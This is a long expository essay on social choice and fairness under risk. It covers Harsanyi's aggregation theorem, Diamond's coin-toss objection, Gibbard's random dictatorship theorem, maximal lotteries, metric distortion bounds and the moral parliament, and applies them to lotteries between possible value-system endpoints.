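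The theorem doesn't determine the numbers aᵢ, which also depend on the scale of each person's utilities. Amartya Sen objected that utilities inferred from choices between gambles may show only how people feel about risk, not how much they gain. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) give an example in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*. Two groups of equal size must choose between policies x and y, and y is worth zero to everyone. In one group 90% of people value x at 1, and in the other 30% do. Everyone else values x at −1. Policy x has the higher total utility. If the second group's utilities were three times as large, y would have the higher total, but everyone would still make the same choices.

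They solve this by combining people's choices instead of their utilities. Suppose the observer must respect every unanimous agreement about how often to pick an option, such as "x at least twice as often as y". They prove that the observer must then choose at random, with probabilities that are a weighted average of the groups' own. With equal weights, x is chosen 60% of the time, however strong people's preferences are.

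That is nearly an argument from a Pareto principle for an endpoint lottery. It is appealing when nobody knows which endpoint has the most at stake, since a group with a 25% weight gets its favourite a quarter of the time however intensely it cares. But the rule depends only on what each group would pick. In the running example, no group would pick m while its own favourite was available, so the observer would never pick it either. The rule avoids comparing intensities, but it excludes m, which every group prefers to the draw.

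The theorem can also apply to one person with conflicting standards. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies it to someone who cares about several measures of an algorithm's quality, and concludes that they should rank algorithms by a weighted sum of those measures. Similarly, a person who could come to value either solitude or community after reflection might score each possible life by both values and choose the one with the highest weighted total. They would still have to choose the weights, but they wouldn't need a lottery.

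### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond's 1967 example has two people with equal claims to one indivisible good, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it.

| Option | Heads | Tails | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between the two options. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake". He concluded that expected utility theory shouldn't bind the observer, even if it binds individuals.

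The attack is on the independence axiom, under which someone who is indifferent between two options must remain so after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. The observer doesn't mind whether A or B gets the good. If each of these options is mixed half and half with a gift to A, the first is still a certain gift to A, and the second becomes the coin toss. The observer must therefore be indifferent between the toss and the certain gift to A.

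The sure-thing principle applies the same idea to events. An observer comparing two options should ignore any event in which they have the same result. If the coin lands heads, A gets the good under both options, so only tails matters, and there the observer doesn't mind who gets it. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that Diamond's preference violates an even weaker condition, State Dominance, under which two options are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands.

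They defend the preference anyway. Under the toss each person has a chance of one half, while under the gift the chances are one and zero, a difference that would appear in a table of chances but not in a table of results. They suggest that a half chance of a good may be worth more than half as much as a certainty of it. If a chance p were worth √p, for instance, two half chances would together be worth about 1.41, compared with 1 for a certainty. They present this attitude as rationally permissible but not required, so it doesn't show that someone who gives everything to A has made a mistake.

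### Replies to Diamond

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", so the observer should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice. Sen objected that this begs the question, because Diamond's example tests what those standards should be. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already settled which positions A and B would occupy, so a direct gift to A doesn't need another draw.

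Broome keeps the axiom but changes how the results are described. Losing a fair toss is different from never having had a chance, so the tails column of the table should include that difference. Once it does, the toss has better results on both heads and tails, and preferring it doesn't violate the axiom. Fleurbaey (2009) largely accepts this in *Assessing risky social situations*, on the ground that having had a chance of winning is a fact about a person's own situation. But an axiom forbids nothing if people can redescribe the results whenever they dislike what it implies. This redescription seems legitimate because B could reasonably care about the difference, though it leaves open how much the difference is worth.

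Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave up the axiom instead. He imagined a mother with one present and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but prefers to decide by a random draw.

An obvious objection is that the mother's reasoning would stop her from ever giving the present away. Suppose the coin favours her daughter. The mother can now hand over the present or toss again, and a new toss would again give both children an equal chance. Her original reason for preferring a toss to a direct gift would therefore apply again after every toss.

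Machina answers that a risk the children have already borne still counts. The mother's son has had his chance and used it up, as he might have used up a share of a cake. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains that on this account people's later preferences still depend on the risks they have already borne, so their later choices always match their plans. Bradley and Stefánsson trace the objection to consequentialism, the assumption that a choice may depend only on what can still happen. The mother can consistently reject this assumption.

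If this is right, B's supporters can't demand a second draw after losing an endpoint lottery merely because it would make the chances equal again. But this argument applies only to people who were in the first draw. If the mother has a third child a year later, that child has not yet had a chance.

### Criteria that count both kinds of equality

An observer who dislikes inequality can look for it in people's prospects or in the results. Looking only at prospects leads to strange verdicts. Fleurbaey imagines that climate change will either help the far north and south and hurt the tropics, or do the reverse. Both outcomes are worse and much more unequal than the present, but nobody's expected utility falls, because everyone might gain. Observers who look only at prospects would call the change harmless even though they know it will end badly. Looking only at results is also a problem, because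 it makes Diamond's toss no better than the gift.

Several economists have therefore combined the two. A simple version, close to one proposed by Gajdos and Maurin in 2004, is

V = δ · W(expected utilities) + (1 − δ) · (expected value of W).

W is a score that falls as inequality rises, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of equal prospects relative to equal results. For two people, one standard choice of W is three quarters of the lower utility plus one quarter of the higher.

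If two endpoints, A and B, have equal weights and δ is one half, giving everything to A scores 0.25. Before a coin toss, each side has an expected utility of 0.5, which scores 0.5. Afterward, one side has 1 and the other has 0, which scores 0.25. The toss therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, which is higher than giving everything to A, as Diamond wanted. The compromise m, worth 0.7 to each side, scores 0.7.

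On this criterion, a coin toss scores 0.25 + 0.25δ, so putting more weight on equal prospects (a higher δ) can raise its score to at most 0.5. Any compromise that gives each side more than half of what total victory would give it therefore scores higher than the toss, whatever the value of δ.

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) proposed scoring a prospect with several sets of weights on people and events and keeping the lowest score. Fleurbaey instead finds, for each possible result, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. The table compares four prospects, using Mongin and Pivato's example weights for Ben-Porath and colleagues' method and a square-root formula for Fleurbaey's.

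| Prospect | Average utility | Ben-Porath and colleagues | Mixed criterion, δ = ½ | Fleurbaey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 1, B gets 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss for the whole good | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Heads: both get 1; tails: both get 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both get 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three criteria that respond to inequality put the toss below the prospects in which A and B do equally well.

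Fleurbaey complains that mixed criteria combine the drawbacks of their two parts, and two examples support him. Suppose the alternative to the toss is a poor compromise worth 0.4 to each side. Both sides prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 0.5, but the mixed criterion scores the compromise at 0.4 and the toss at 0.375. Now suppose the alternative is a certain result in which A gets 1 and B gets 0.05. The criterion scores this at 0.2875, so it favours the toss, even though either result of the toss would score only 0.25. The observer would be choosing the toss knowing that they will like its result less than the certain one.

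His own criterion avoids the second mistake, but it can still go against both sides' preferences on the first choice. It also counts the toss's fairness only if the utilities already include it. He left that problem for later work, and Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) took it up in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*.

These criteria are for an impartial observer. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, uses the same structure for someone with a stake in the matter. A man finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to tell his brother, who is just as keen, and toss a coin for it. He loses α units of satisfaction for each unit by which his brother is ahead (envy) and β for each unit by which he is ahead himself (guilt). If α is larger than β, he will share the chance equally only when

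δ ≥ (1 + α − β) / (α + β).

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.6, δ has to be at least 0.87. If β is below one half, no value of δ is high enough, and the brother who found the ticket keeps it. A group that already controls the future is in his position, and it might sincerely value equal chances and still not agree to a draw.

### Deciding as one would with full information

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives everyone a higher expected utility than any alternative. They think it is sometimes right to overrule both sides when both prefer such an option.

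In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind. Teresa, a stranger, can give them one of two medicines. The first leaves both considerably impaired, with a utility of 0.8 each. The second leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other severely impaired (0.65), and each child has an equal chance of perfect sight. Since the second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, a guardian acting for either of them would ask for it.

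Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. She would choose the equal medicine if she knew who the unlucky one would be, whether Bill or Adam. So even without full information, she can work out what she would choose if she had it, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it would be irrational to choose anything else now. The guardians' agreement counts for little, because it lasts only while neither knows what will happen to his own child.

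An endpoint lottery has the same structure, because someone is certain to lose but no one knows in advance who. Suppose A and B must choose between a coin toss that gives the winner everything and a compromise worth 0.45 to each. Both prefer the toss. But an observer who would choose the compromise over giving everything to a known winner should also choose it over the toss, because not knowing who will lose doesn't make the loss any smaller.

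People's prospects depend on how one describes them. A and B each have an expected utility of 0.5, but "whoever loses" has an expected utility of zero, even though that person is either A or B. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is not completely defined as it stands.

The argument doesn't rule out every draw. An observer who cares only about the total would rather give everything to a known winner (a total of 1) than accept the compromise (0.9), so this observer has no objection to the toss. The losers' chances may also count. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take no position on this, but if they do count, full information includes the fact that the loser had a fair chance. By the W score used above, a result of 1 and 0 is worth 0.25. The fairness of the toss would have to add 0.2 for that result to match the poor compromise, and 0.45 to match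 one worth 0.7 to each side. It is hard to believe that having had a chance and lost is worth that much.

Consent is a more serious difficulty. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve tentatively conclude that Teresa could overrule even rational adults who know as much as she does. They argue that such adults would still lack full information, and that the medicine is Teresa's to give, so she denies them no choice they have a right to make. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone acting as Adam and Bill's agent might have good reason to do what both want. Nobody obviously owns the future as Teresa owns the medicine. If A's and B's supporters are the people entitled to decide, and they freely agree to toss a coin, it isn't clear who could overrule them. But their agreement doesn't bind anyone else who has to live with the result.

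The argument doesn't cover a single person whose reflection has several possible endpoints. If they knew it would end at solitude, they would choose solitude, and if they knew it would end at community, they would choose community. No option is best in both cases, so they can't infer what they would choose with full information. For them, an uncertain endpoint is more like an ordinary gamble than like a draw between Adam and Bill.

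### What the loser can still say

After A wins, B's supporters can't say that they had no chance, and Machina's argument rebuts a demand for another toss. They can still object that nobody had to hold a draw in which the loser got nothing. If m was available, they went from a possible 0.7 to zero so that A's supporters could go from 0.7 to 1. The loser of a kidney lottery can't make this objection, because half a kidney is useless to either patient. Better odds for B wouldn't remove the objection, which depends on what else was available and on whether B's supporters were free to refuse the draw.

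*Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) gives an example of how much fairness before a lottery is resolved can differ from fairness afterward. Tina fishes for tuna and Sam for salmon, and they must divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds each yield five tons of tuna and five tons of salmon. The third is unexplored and, for each species separately, has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons and otherwise holds none. If Tina takes the two known grounds and Sam takes the third, each expects ten tons, so neither envies the other beforehand. But the chance that neither will envy the other afterward is only 0.99%. If they take one known ground each and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina envies Sam beforehand, but there is a 99% chance that neither will envy the other afterward.

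An even draw between A and B is more extreme than the fishers' first division. Neither side has reason to envy the other's chances, but the loser is certain to envy the winner's result, because the outcome fully satisfies one value system and provides nothing of particular value under the other.

### Whether history has already held the lottery

If a lottery need not be repeated once it has been held, the people in power might argue that history already served as one, because luck partly determined which religions spread and which states grew rich. Harsanyi's great lottery of life extends this argument to birth, since in a sense anyone could have been born as anyone else.

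Taken that far, the argument would count even slavery as the result of a fair draw, because a slave could have been born as the owner. Tossing a coin for a kidney would be no fairer than giving it to a friend, because both patients had already been through the lottery of birth. The argument also doesn't help the people in power, because Harsanyi used the idea to defend maximizing the weighted sum, which in the running example means adopting m, not leaving the present winners in charge. Mongin and Pivato also give a technical reply, taken from Grant and colleagues (2010), that an observer needn't apply the same axioms to a lottery over who someone is as to a lottery over what happens.

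A more modest version points to particular accidents, such as a battle that could have gone either way. Machina's mother, by contrast, decides to toss before she knows who will win, and both children are in the draw. Suppose she instead gave the present to her favourite and then remembered that a coin she tossed last week came up heads. Someone who already knows the winner can nearly always find an accident that favoured the winner, so the choice of accident lets back in all the bad reasons that Stone thinks a lottery is supposed to keep out.

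Groups' chances of prevailing in history were also unequal. Many groups, like the fisherman who always sails alone in Saunders's example, never had much chance. People also disagree about what the odds were. The victors' descendants may say that a battle could have gone either way, while the descendants of the defeated say that the outcome was never in doubt. Mongin and Pivato show that this kind of disagreement can make Harsanyi's premises contradict each other. This happens when two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities but rank at least one pair of options the same way. People can avoid this problem by using a randomizing device whose odds they all accept.

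A lottery can use a draw that has already happened, provided that nobody has seen the result and everyone agrees to abide by it before seeing it. Under those conditions, a coin tossed yesterday and kept under a cup is as good as one tossed tomorrow. The historical accidents that people cite as a lottery don't qualify, because everyone has already seen the results.

An accident in one person's life doesn't need to pass a test of fairness between people. Someone who happened to read a book that led them toward solitude has not taken anyone else's turn, so they can keep pursuing solitude without holding a lottery. They would have more reason to reconsider if they learned that someone had given them the book to make them solitary.

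## What voting theorems show about random dictatorship

Philosophers and welfare economists usually take people's values as known, but voting theorists start from ballots, which people can fill in dishonestly. Random dictatorship gets its strongest formal support from this problem. Any voting rule that never rewards a dishonest ballot and never chooses an option that everyone ranks below another must be a random dictatorship.

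### The rule and the theorem

The result comes from Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Each of n voters ranks a finite list of options without ties, and a "decision scheme" turns the rankings into a probability for each option. Random dictatorship is the scheme

p(x) = the sum of wᵢ over all voters i who rank x first,

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and do not depend on the ballots. With equal weights, this is lottery voting, in which one ballot drawn from a hat decides. Nothing below the top line of a ballot has any effect.

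A scheme is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other ballots are and for every utility scale that fits the voter's true ranking. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. The voter then gets whatever they ranked first, so they should rank their favourite first.

Rules designed to find compromises can reward lying. Suppose an official asks the supporters of A, B and C how much each option in the running example is worth to them, and adopts the option with the highest weighted total. If everyone is honest, the compromise m wins with 0.675, against 0.40 for a. But if A's supporters say that m is worth nothing to them, m's total drops to 0.395 and a wins, which gives them 1 instead of 0.7.

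Gibbard's main theorem is that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over schemes of two kinds: "unilateral" schemes, in which only one voter's ballot has any effect, and "duple" schemes, in which only two options can ever win. For example, drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple schemes. A voter who lies can change the result of that vote only by making the option they like less win.

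In the proof, a voter swaps two neighbouring options, x and y, on their ballot. In a strategyproof scheme, this can only move probability between x and y. If it also changed the chance of a third option, a voter with suitable utilities could gain by making the swap or by reversing it. Gibbard then shows that the amount moved is the sum of two terms. One depends only on how each voter ranks x against y, as in a duple scheme. The other depends only on the ranking of the voter who made the swap, as in a unilateral scheme.

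The random dictatorship result is a corollary that Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. It adds the conditions that there are at least three options and that an option has no chance if everyone ranks some other option above it. These conditions exclude duple schemes, because everyone might prefer a third option to both members of the pair. That leaves schemes in which one voter, k, has all the influence. Suppose k prefers x to y. If everyone else did too, y would have no chance. But the other ballots have no effect, so y has no chance however the others vote. The same argument works for every pair of options, so the scheme always picks k's favourite.

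The theorem holds only when there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. With two options, majority rule is strategyproof. If the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own position, choosing the median voter's favourite is also strategyproof.

Ties complicate matters too. Gibbard imagines a dictator who is indifferent among several favourites and lets a "prime henchman" choose among them. This is strategyproof, but it is not a lottery over unilateral and duple schemes. In the random version, called random serial dictatorship, a lottery orders the voters, and each in turn narrows down the options that earlier voters left tied. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), this is still strategyproof and never picks an option that everyone ranks below another. It would be an easy improvement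 to an endpoint lottery. If the winning endpoint is indifferent to what happens in distant galaxies, the endpoint drawn second could decide that.

### Equal treatment and equal weights

The theorem allows one voter to have 99% of the weight. Each of the n voters must have weight 1/n if the rule also meets a further condition, that exchanging two voters' ballots never changes each option's chance of winning. If one voter had more weight than another, exchanging their ballots would change those chances whenever the two had different favourites.

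This condition supports weights of 40%, 35% and 25% if the voters are people and those are the shares of people whose reflection leads to A, B and C. If the voters were the three endpoints, it would give each endpoint one third. The theorem doesn't determine who the voters should be, because the list of voters is one of its inputs. It also provides no way to divide one person's ticket among several possible endpoints.

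Gibbard did not regard his theorem as a recommendation. In a 1973 article he said that drawing a ballot "leaves too much to chance". In 1977 he called any lottery over unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions", and concluded that preventing manipulation required far too great a sacrifice. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule that relies less on chance and respects unanimity is still either manipulable or dictatorial.

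Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, see the result more favourably. The corresponding theorem for rules without chance leaves only a permanent dictator, whereas a lottery that gives every voter an equal chance is at least fair to all of them. Whether the lottery is worth its drawbacks depends on how much damage dishonest ballots would otherwise do.

### Strategyproofness without ballots

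In Arbital's description of CEV, the system works out people's idealized values itself instead of asking them to vote. If it could do this accurately whatever people said or did, lying would be pointless under any rule for combining the results. The official in the earlier example could then safely add up the values and choose m, and Gibbard's theorem would give no reason to prefer random dictatorship.

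A real system would have to infer values from evidence, and people can tamper with evidence. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that watches several people act, infers what they value and then acts for all of them. If people care much more about what the robot does later than about what they do while it watches, Gibbard's theorems apply to their actions as they do to ballots.

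In one simulation, two people each demonstrated a path across a small grid, and a robot pooled the paths to infer a single goal. The second person valued two features of the grid. That person did best by acting honestly when the first person valued one of the same features, but did better by taking a misleading path when the first person cared only about a third feature.

People also lose something when they act against their own values. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, showed that people reveal their values honestly if they have to earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. That condition would be hard to meet when the whole future is at stake, since almost everything of value would come after the observation ends.

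Even if people's values were read perfectly, there would be other ways to manipulate the result. The simplest is to change who is in the pool. Suppose that in a pool of 100 people, 40 support A, 35 support B, and 25 support C, and C's supporters then bring in 20 more. C's chance of winning rises from 25% to 37.5% and A's falls from 40% to 33.3%, so C goes from the least likely winner to the most likely, even though nobody has lied about their values.

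In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer studies elections in which people can secretly vote more than once. He shows that only one kind of rule treats all options alike and never rewards anyone for casting extra votes or staying home. Such a rule sometimes picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if there is none. Random dictatorship is not a rule of this kind, so it depends on a reliable register of who is entitled to vote.

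People could also manipulate the reflection process by choosing the order of arguments. If putting one argument earlier moved a fifth of B's supporters to A, A's weight would rise from 40 to 47 and B's would fall from 35 to 28. It might be hard to show that the new order was worse than the old one. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of manipulation, because it assumes that the voters, their weights and their true rankings are fixed.

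### When everyone would rather not draw

In the running example, all three endpoints would do better ex ante with m than with the lottery. But each possible result of the lottery is efficient ex post, so looking at the results one at a time doesn't reveal this loss. Once a has won, for example, any change would make A's supporters worse off.

Gibbard proved that the only strategyproof rules that avoid this defect are outright dictatorships. His proof uses an option much like m. Voter k, who has weight w, ranks x first, and everyone else ranks z first. Everyone's utility is 1 for their own favourite and 0 for the other side's, so the lottery is worth w to k and 1 − w to each of the others. A further option y is worth slightly more than w to k and slightly more than 1 − w to the others. Every voter prefers y to the lottery, but a random dictatorship never picks it. Such a case can be constructed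 whenever at least two voters have some weight.

The gap does not always exist. Suppose, as in the running example, that each endpoint's favourite is worth 1 to that endpoint and 0 to the others. The lottery is then efficient ex ante exactly when no available option's values add up to more than 1 across the endpoints. The lottery's expected values add up to 1 (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25). If no option has a higher sum, no mixture of options does either, so a gain for one endpoint has to be a loss for another. If some option has a higher sum, as m does with 2, moving a little probability to it creates a surplus, and adjusting the other probabilities can then make every endpoint better off.

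An option can therefore be useful even if one side would reject it on its own. Suppose m were worth only 0.3 to B, less than the 0.35 B expects from the lottery. An 80% chance of m and a 20% chance of b would still give A, B and C expected values of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.48.

The lottery wastes nothing if the endpoints rank strictly incompatible options first and all of them assign almost no value to compromises. It also wastes nothing if all endpoints rank the same option first, because any draw would then pick it.

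Rankings alone don't show whether people would prefer m to the draw. If m were worth 0.2 to each endpoint instead of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, all the rankings would stay the same, but everyone would prefer the draw. Random dictatorship does meet a weaker standard that needs only rankings. According to Brandl and colleagues, no other lottery is sure to be better for everyone on every utility scale that fits the ballots. This is reassuring if only rankings are available, but a process that could work out people's idealized values would presumably also reveal how much they value m.

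### Maximal lotteries

A rule can use more of each ranking and still allow for chance. The economist Peter Fishburn proposed maximal lotteries in 1984, and others found versions of the idea independently. Let M(x, y) be the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every option y,

Σₓ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0.

No option has an expected majority over a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery is also an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name an option and a randomly chosen voter picks the one they like better.

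In the running example, m beats a by 60% to 40%, b by 65% to 35%, c by 75% to 25%, and the status quo s unanimously. This makes m the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every rival by a majority. A maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it chooses m with certainty.

The maximal lottery uses chance when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose A ranks three other options x > y > z, B ranks them y > z > x, and C ranks them z > x > y. With the usual weights, x beats y by 30 points, y beats z by 50, and z beats x by 20. The maximal lottery then gives x a 50% chance, y 20%, and z 30%. The table compares the two rules.

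| Available options | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, m, s | a 40%, b 35%, c 25% | m |
| a, b, c, s | a 40%, b 35%, c 25% | s |
| a, b, c | a 40%, b 35%, c 25% | a |
| x, y, z (circular majorities) | x 40%, y 35%, z 25% | x 50%, y 20%, z 30% |

The second row shows a serious problem with maximal lotteries. Without m, majorities prefer the status quo to each endpoint's favourite, so the rule keeps everyone at 0.1, although they would all prefer a lottery over those favourites. The rule selects m only because m ranks well, and it doesn't distinguish a good compromise from a nearly worthless one. In the third row, A has 40% of the weight and gets everything. With two options, a maximal lottery is ordinary majority rule, so it does nothing for the persistent minorities that lottery voting is meant to help.

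On the other hand, it leaves much less to chance. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. In simulations with 15 voters, the probability of one fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. Random dictatorship leaves the result to chance in almost every election. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries would be more acceptable for a small group that votes repeatedly on where to meet than for a high-stakes political election, partly because luck can't even out over a single vote.

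Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. As Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Gibbard's theorem implies that no strategyproof rule always picks the Condorcet winner. A single voter can't gain by lying when there is a strict Condorcet winner, but an organized group may. Suppose all of A's supporters falsely rank b second, above m. Now b beats m, m beats a, and a beats b, and the maximal lottery gives a 67%, b 27% and m 7%. The expected value for A's supporters rises only from 0.70 to about 0.71, and they face a 27% risk of b. Lying would achieve nothing if the process could read their values directly.

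In this example, maximal lotteries are also less sensitive to changes in the pool. If C's supporters add 20 people, m still beats every rival, so they gain nothing. Under random dictatorship, each additional supporter improves a group's chances, so every group has a reason to recruit.

### Near-copies of an option

People who can't change the pool might try to change the list of options. If a rule picked an option at random from a, b and c, A's supporters could add a near-copy, a′, and raise their chance of getting one or the other from one third to one half. This would not work under random dictatorship or a maximal lottery. Under random dictatorship, a and a′ would split A's 40%, and b and c would keep their chances. The maximal lottery would still choose m. This protection would not help if someone counted one endpoint several times and gave each copy its own weight, because that copies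 voters rather than options.

The two rules differ in how they choose among the copies. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, discuss an example in which option a has a 50% chance and two versions of another option, b and b′, share the rest. Two thirds of voters prefer b to b′. A rule that would give b a two-thirds chance if only b and b′ were available should divide their shared 50% in the same proportion, giving b one third and b′ one sixth. Brandl and Brandt call this requirement composition-consistency.

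Random dictatorship fails this test. If everyone who prefers b′ to b ranks a first, b′ has no chance of being chosen, because the rule doesn't use a's supporters' rankings of b and b′. Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both composition-consistency and a second condition, under which a lottery that two separate groups would each choose remains a choice when they vote together. Random dictatorship satisfies the second condition. The original proof treated the electorate as a set of proportions, and Brandl and Brandt extended it to finite numbers of voters.

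An endpoint lottery can therefore be wasteful even if there is no grand compromise like m, because a winner that cares only about its own values has no reason to make even very small concessions. Suppose b′ is the same as b except that it leaves a few galaxies to the supporters of A and C. It is worth 0.99 to B, and 0.3 each to A and C, who get nothing from b. If B wins the draw and cares only about its own values, it will choose b, gaining 0.01 for itself and denying A and C 0.3 each. Between these two options, a maximal lottery would pick b′, which 65% prefer.

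### A bound on the average loss

Computer scientists have studied how much worse random dictatorship can be than the best possible choice. In metric voting, voters and options are points in an unknown space, and an option is worse the greater its total distance from the voters. The rule uses only voters' rankings of the options. Its "distortion" is the highest possible ratio of the expected total distance of its chosen option to the lowest total distance of any option.

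For random dictatorship with n equally weighted voters, the distortion is at most 3 − 2/n, a result that *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) credits to Anshelevich and Postl. The proof is short. Let o be the best option, and suppose the draw picks voter i, whose favourite is x. Another voter j can reach x by going from j to o, from o to i, and then from i to x. Since i likes x at least as much as o, the last leg is no longer than the one before it, so

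d(j, x) ≤ d(j, o) + 2d(i, o).

If the draw picks voter i, the distance from i to the winning option is at most d(i, o). The total distance from all voters to the winning option is at most their total distance to o plus 2(n − 1) · d(i, o). Averaging this bound over all the voters the draw might pick gives 1 + 2(n − 1)/n, or 3 − 2/n, times the total distance to o.

Three is also the best that any rule without chance can guarantee. Suppose two voters disagree about two options. One voter may be exactly at their favourite, while the other is almost halfway between the options and so nearly indifferent. If the rule picks the second voter's favourite, the voters' total distance from the chosen option is about 1.5 times the distance between the options, compared with about 0.5 times for the other choice, a ratio of 3. The rankings don't show which voter is nearly indifferent, so any rule without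 chance can make this mistake. A coin toss reduces the expected ratio to 2.

Some randomized rules have lower distortion than random dictatorship. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that one such rule has a distortion of at most 2.1248. No randomized rule can have a distortion below 2.11264.

Random dictatorship can't be adjusted to match this, because no rule that always picks some voter's favourite can guarantee a distortion below 3. Maximal lotteries also have a distortion of 3. The improved rules extend the game behind maximal lotteries. In one version, the first player draws two options from a lottery, an opponent names a third, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. Drawing one option from the first player's optimal lottery gives a distortion of 7/3.

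The bound of 3 is less reassuring for endpoints than it looks, because it assumes that costs behave like distances. If m is 0.3 away from both A's and B's supporters, the two groups can be at most 0.6 apart, so if each group stands exactly at its own favourite, neither favourite can be more than 0.6 from the other group. In the running example, with cost measured as 1 minus value, m has a cost of 0.3 for both A and B, but each side's favourite has a cost of 1 for the other. Metric voting therefore rules out the situation in which a compromise is most valuable. If m were worth 0.9 to everyone, the lottery's average cost would be 0.655 and m's would be 0.1, a ratio of more than 6.

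The bound also applies only to the average over possible draws. Suppose 99 voters stand at one option, and a single voter stands at another option one unit away. The total distance between the voters and the chosen option is 1 if the majority's favourite is chosen and 99 if the other is. Random dictatorship has an expected total distance of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98, well within the bound, but there is a 1% chance that the total will be 99 times the smallest possible.

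## Models in which value systems bargain before the draw

A plain draw never produces the compromise m, but people who know a draw is coming can agree on m beforehand. This idea comes mostly from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly for their own benefit, but might give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away their influence on nearly everything else to get that.

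### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend a voting rule for this parliament called proportional chances voting. It has four steps:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, such as one for each percentage point.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
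3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

Without the second step, this would be random dictatorship. Newberry and Ord avoid that name because a delegate may have voted for a compromise, so the draw might not give any delegate everything they want.

In their main example, Kira is choosing dinner and has some credence in each of four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism that differ over whose welfare counts, and each permits only the dish it ranks best.

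| Dish | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Linguine with clams | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Lentil curry | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she will order the pork pie, which she is 60% sure is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she will order the linguine. In the parliament, 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie and 10 strongly oppose the clams, but nobody strongly opposes the curry. For the delegates who count only humans, the curry is just a slightly less enjoyable dinner. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win, although few delegates would put it first.

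The threat of a draw matters most to large groups, because it takes away their power to win outright. Suppose A's delegates in the running example held 55% of the seats instead of 40%. Under majority rule they could impose a and would have no reason to negotiate. A draw would give them an expected value of only 0.55, so they would prefer m, which is worth 0.7 to them. With more than 70% of the seats, they would prefer the draw to m and hold out for a compromise closer to a. Small groups also have bargaining power, because each vote for c takes a percentage point of probability from options that the others prefer. A's and B's delegates therefore gain by finding something that C's delegates can support.

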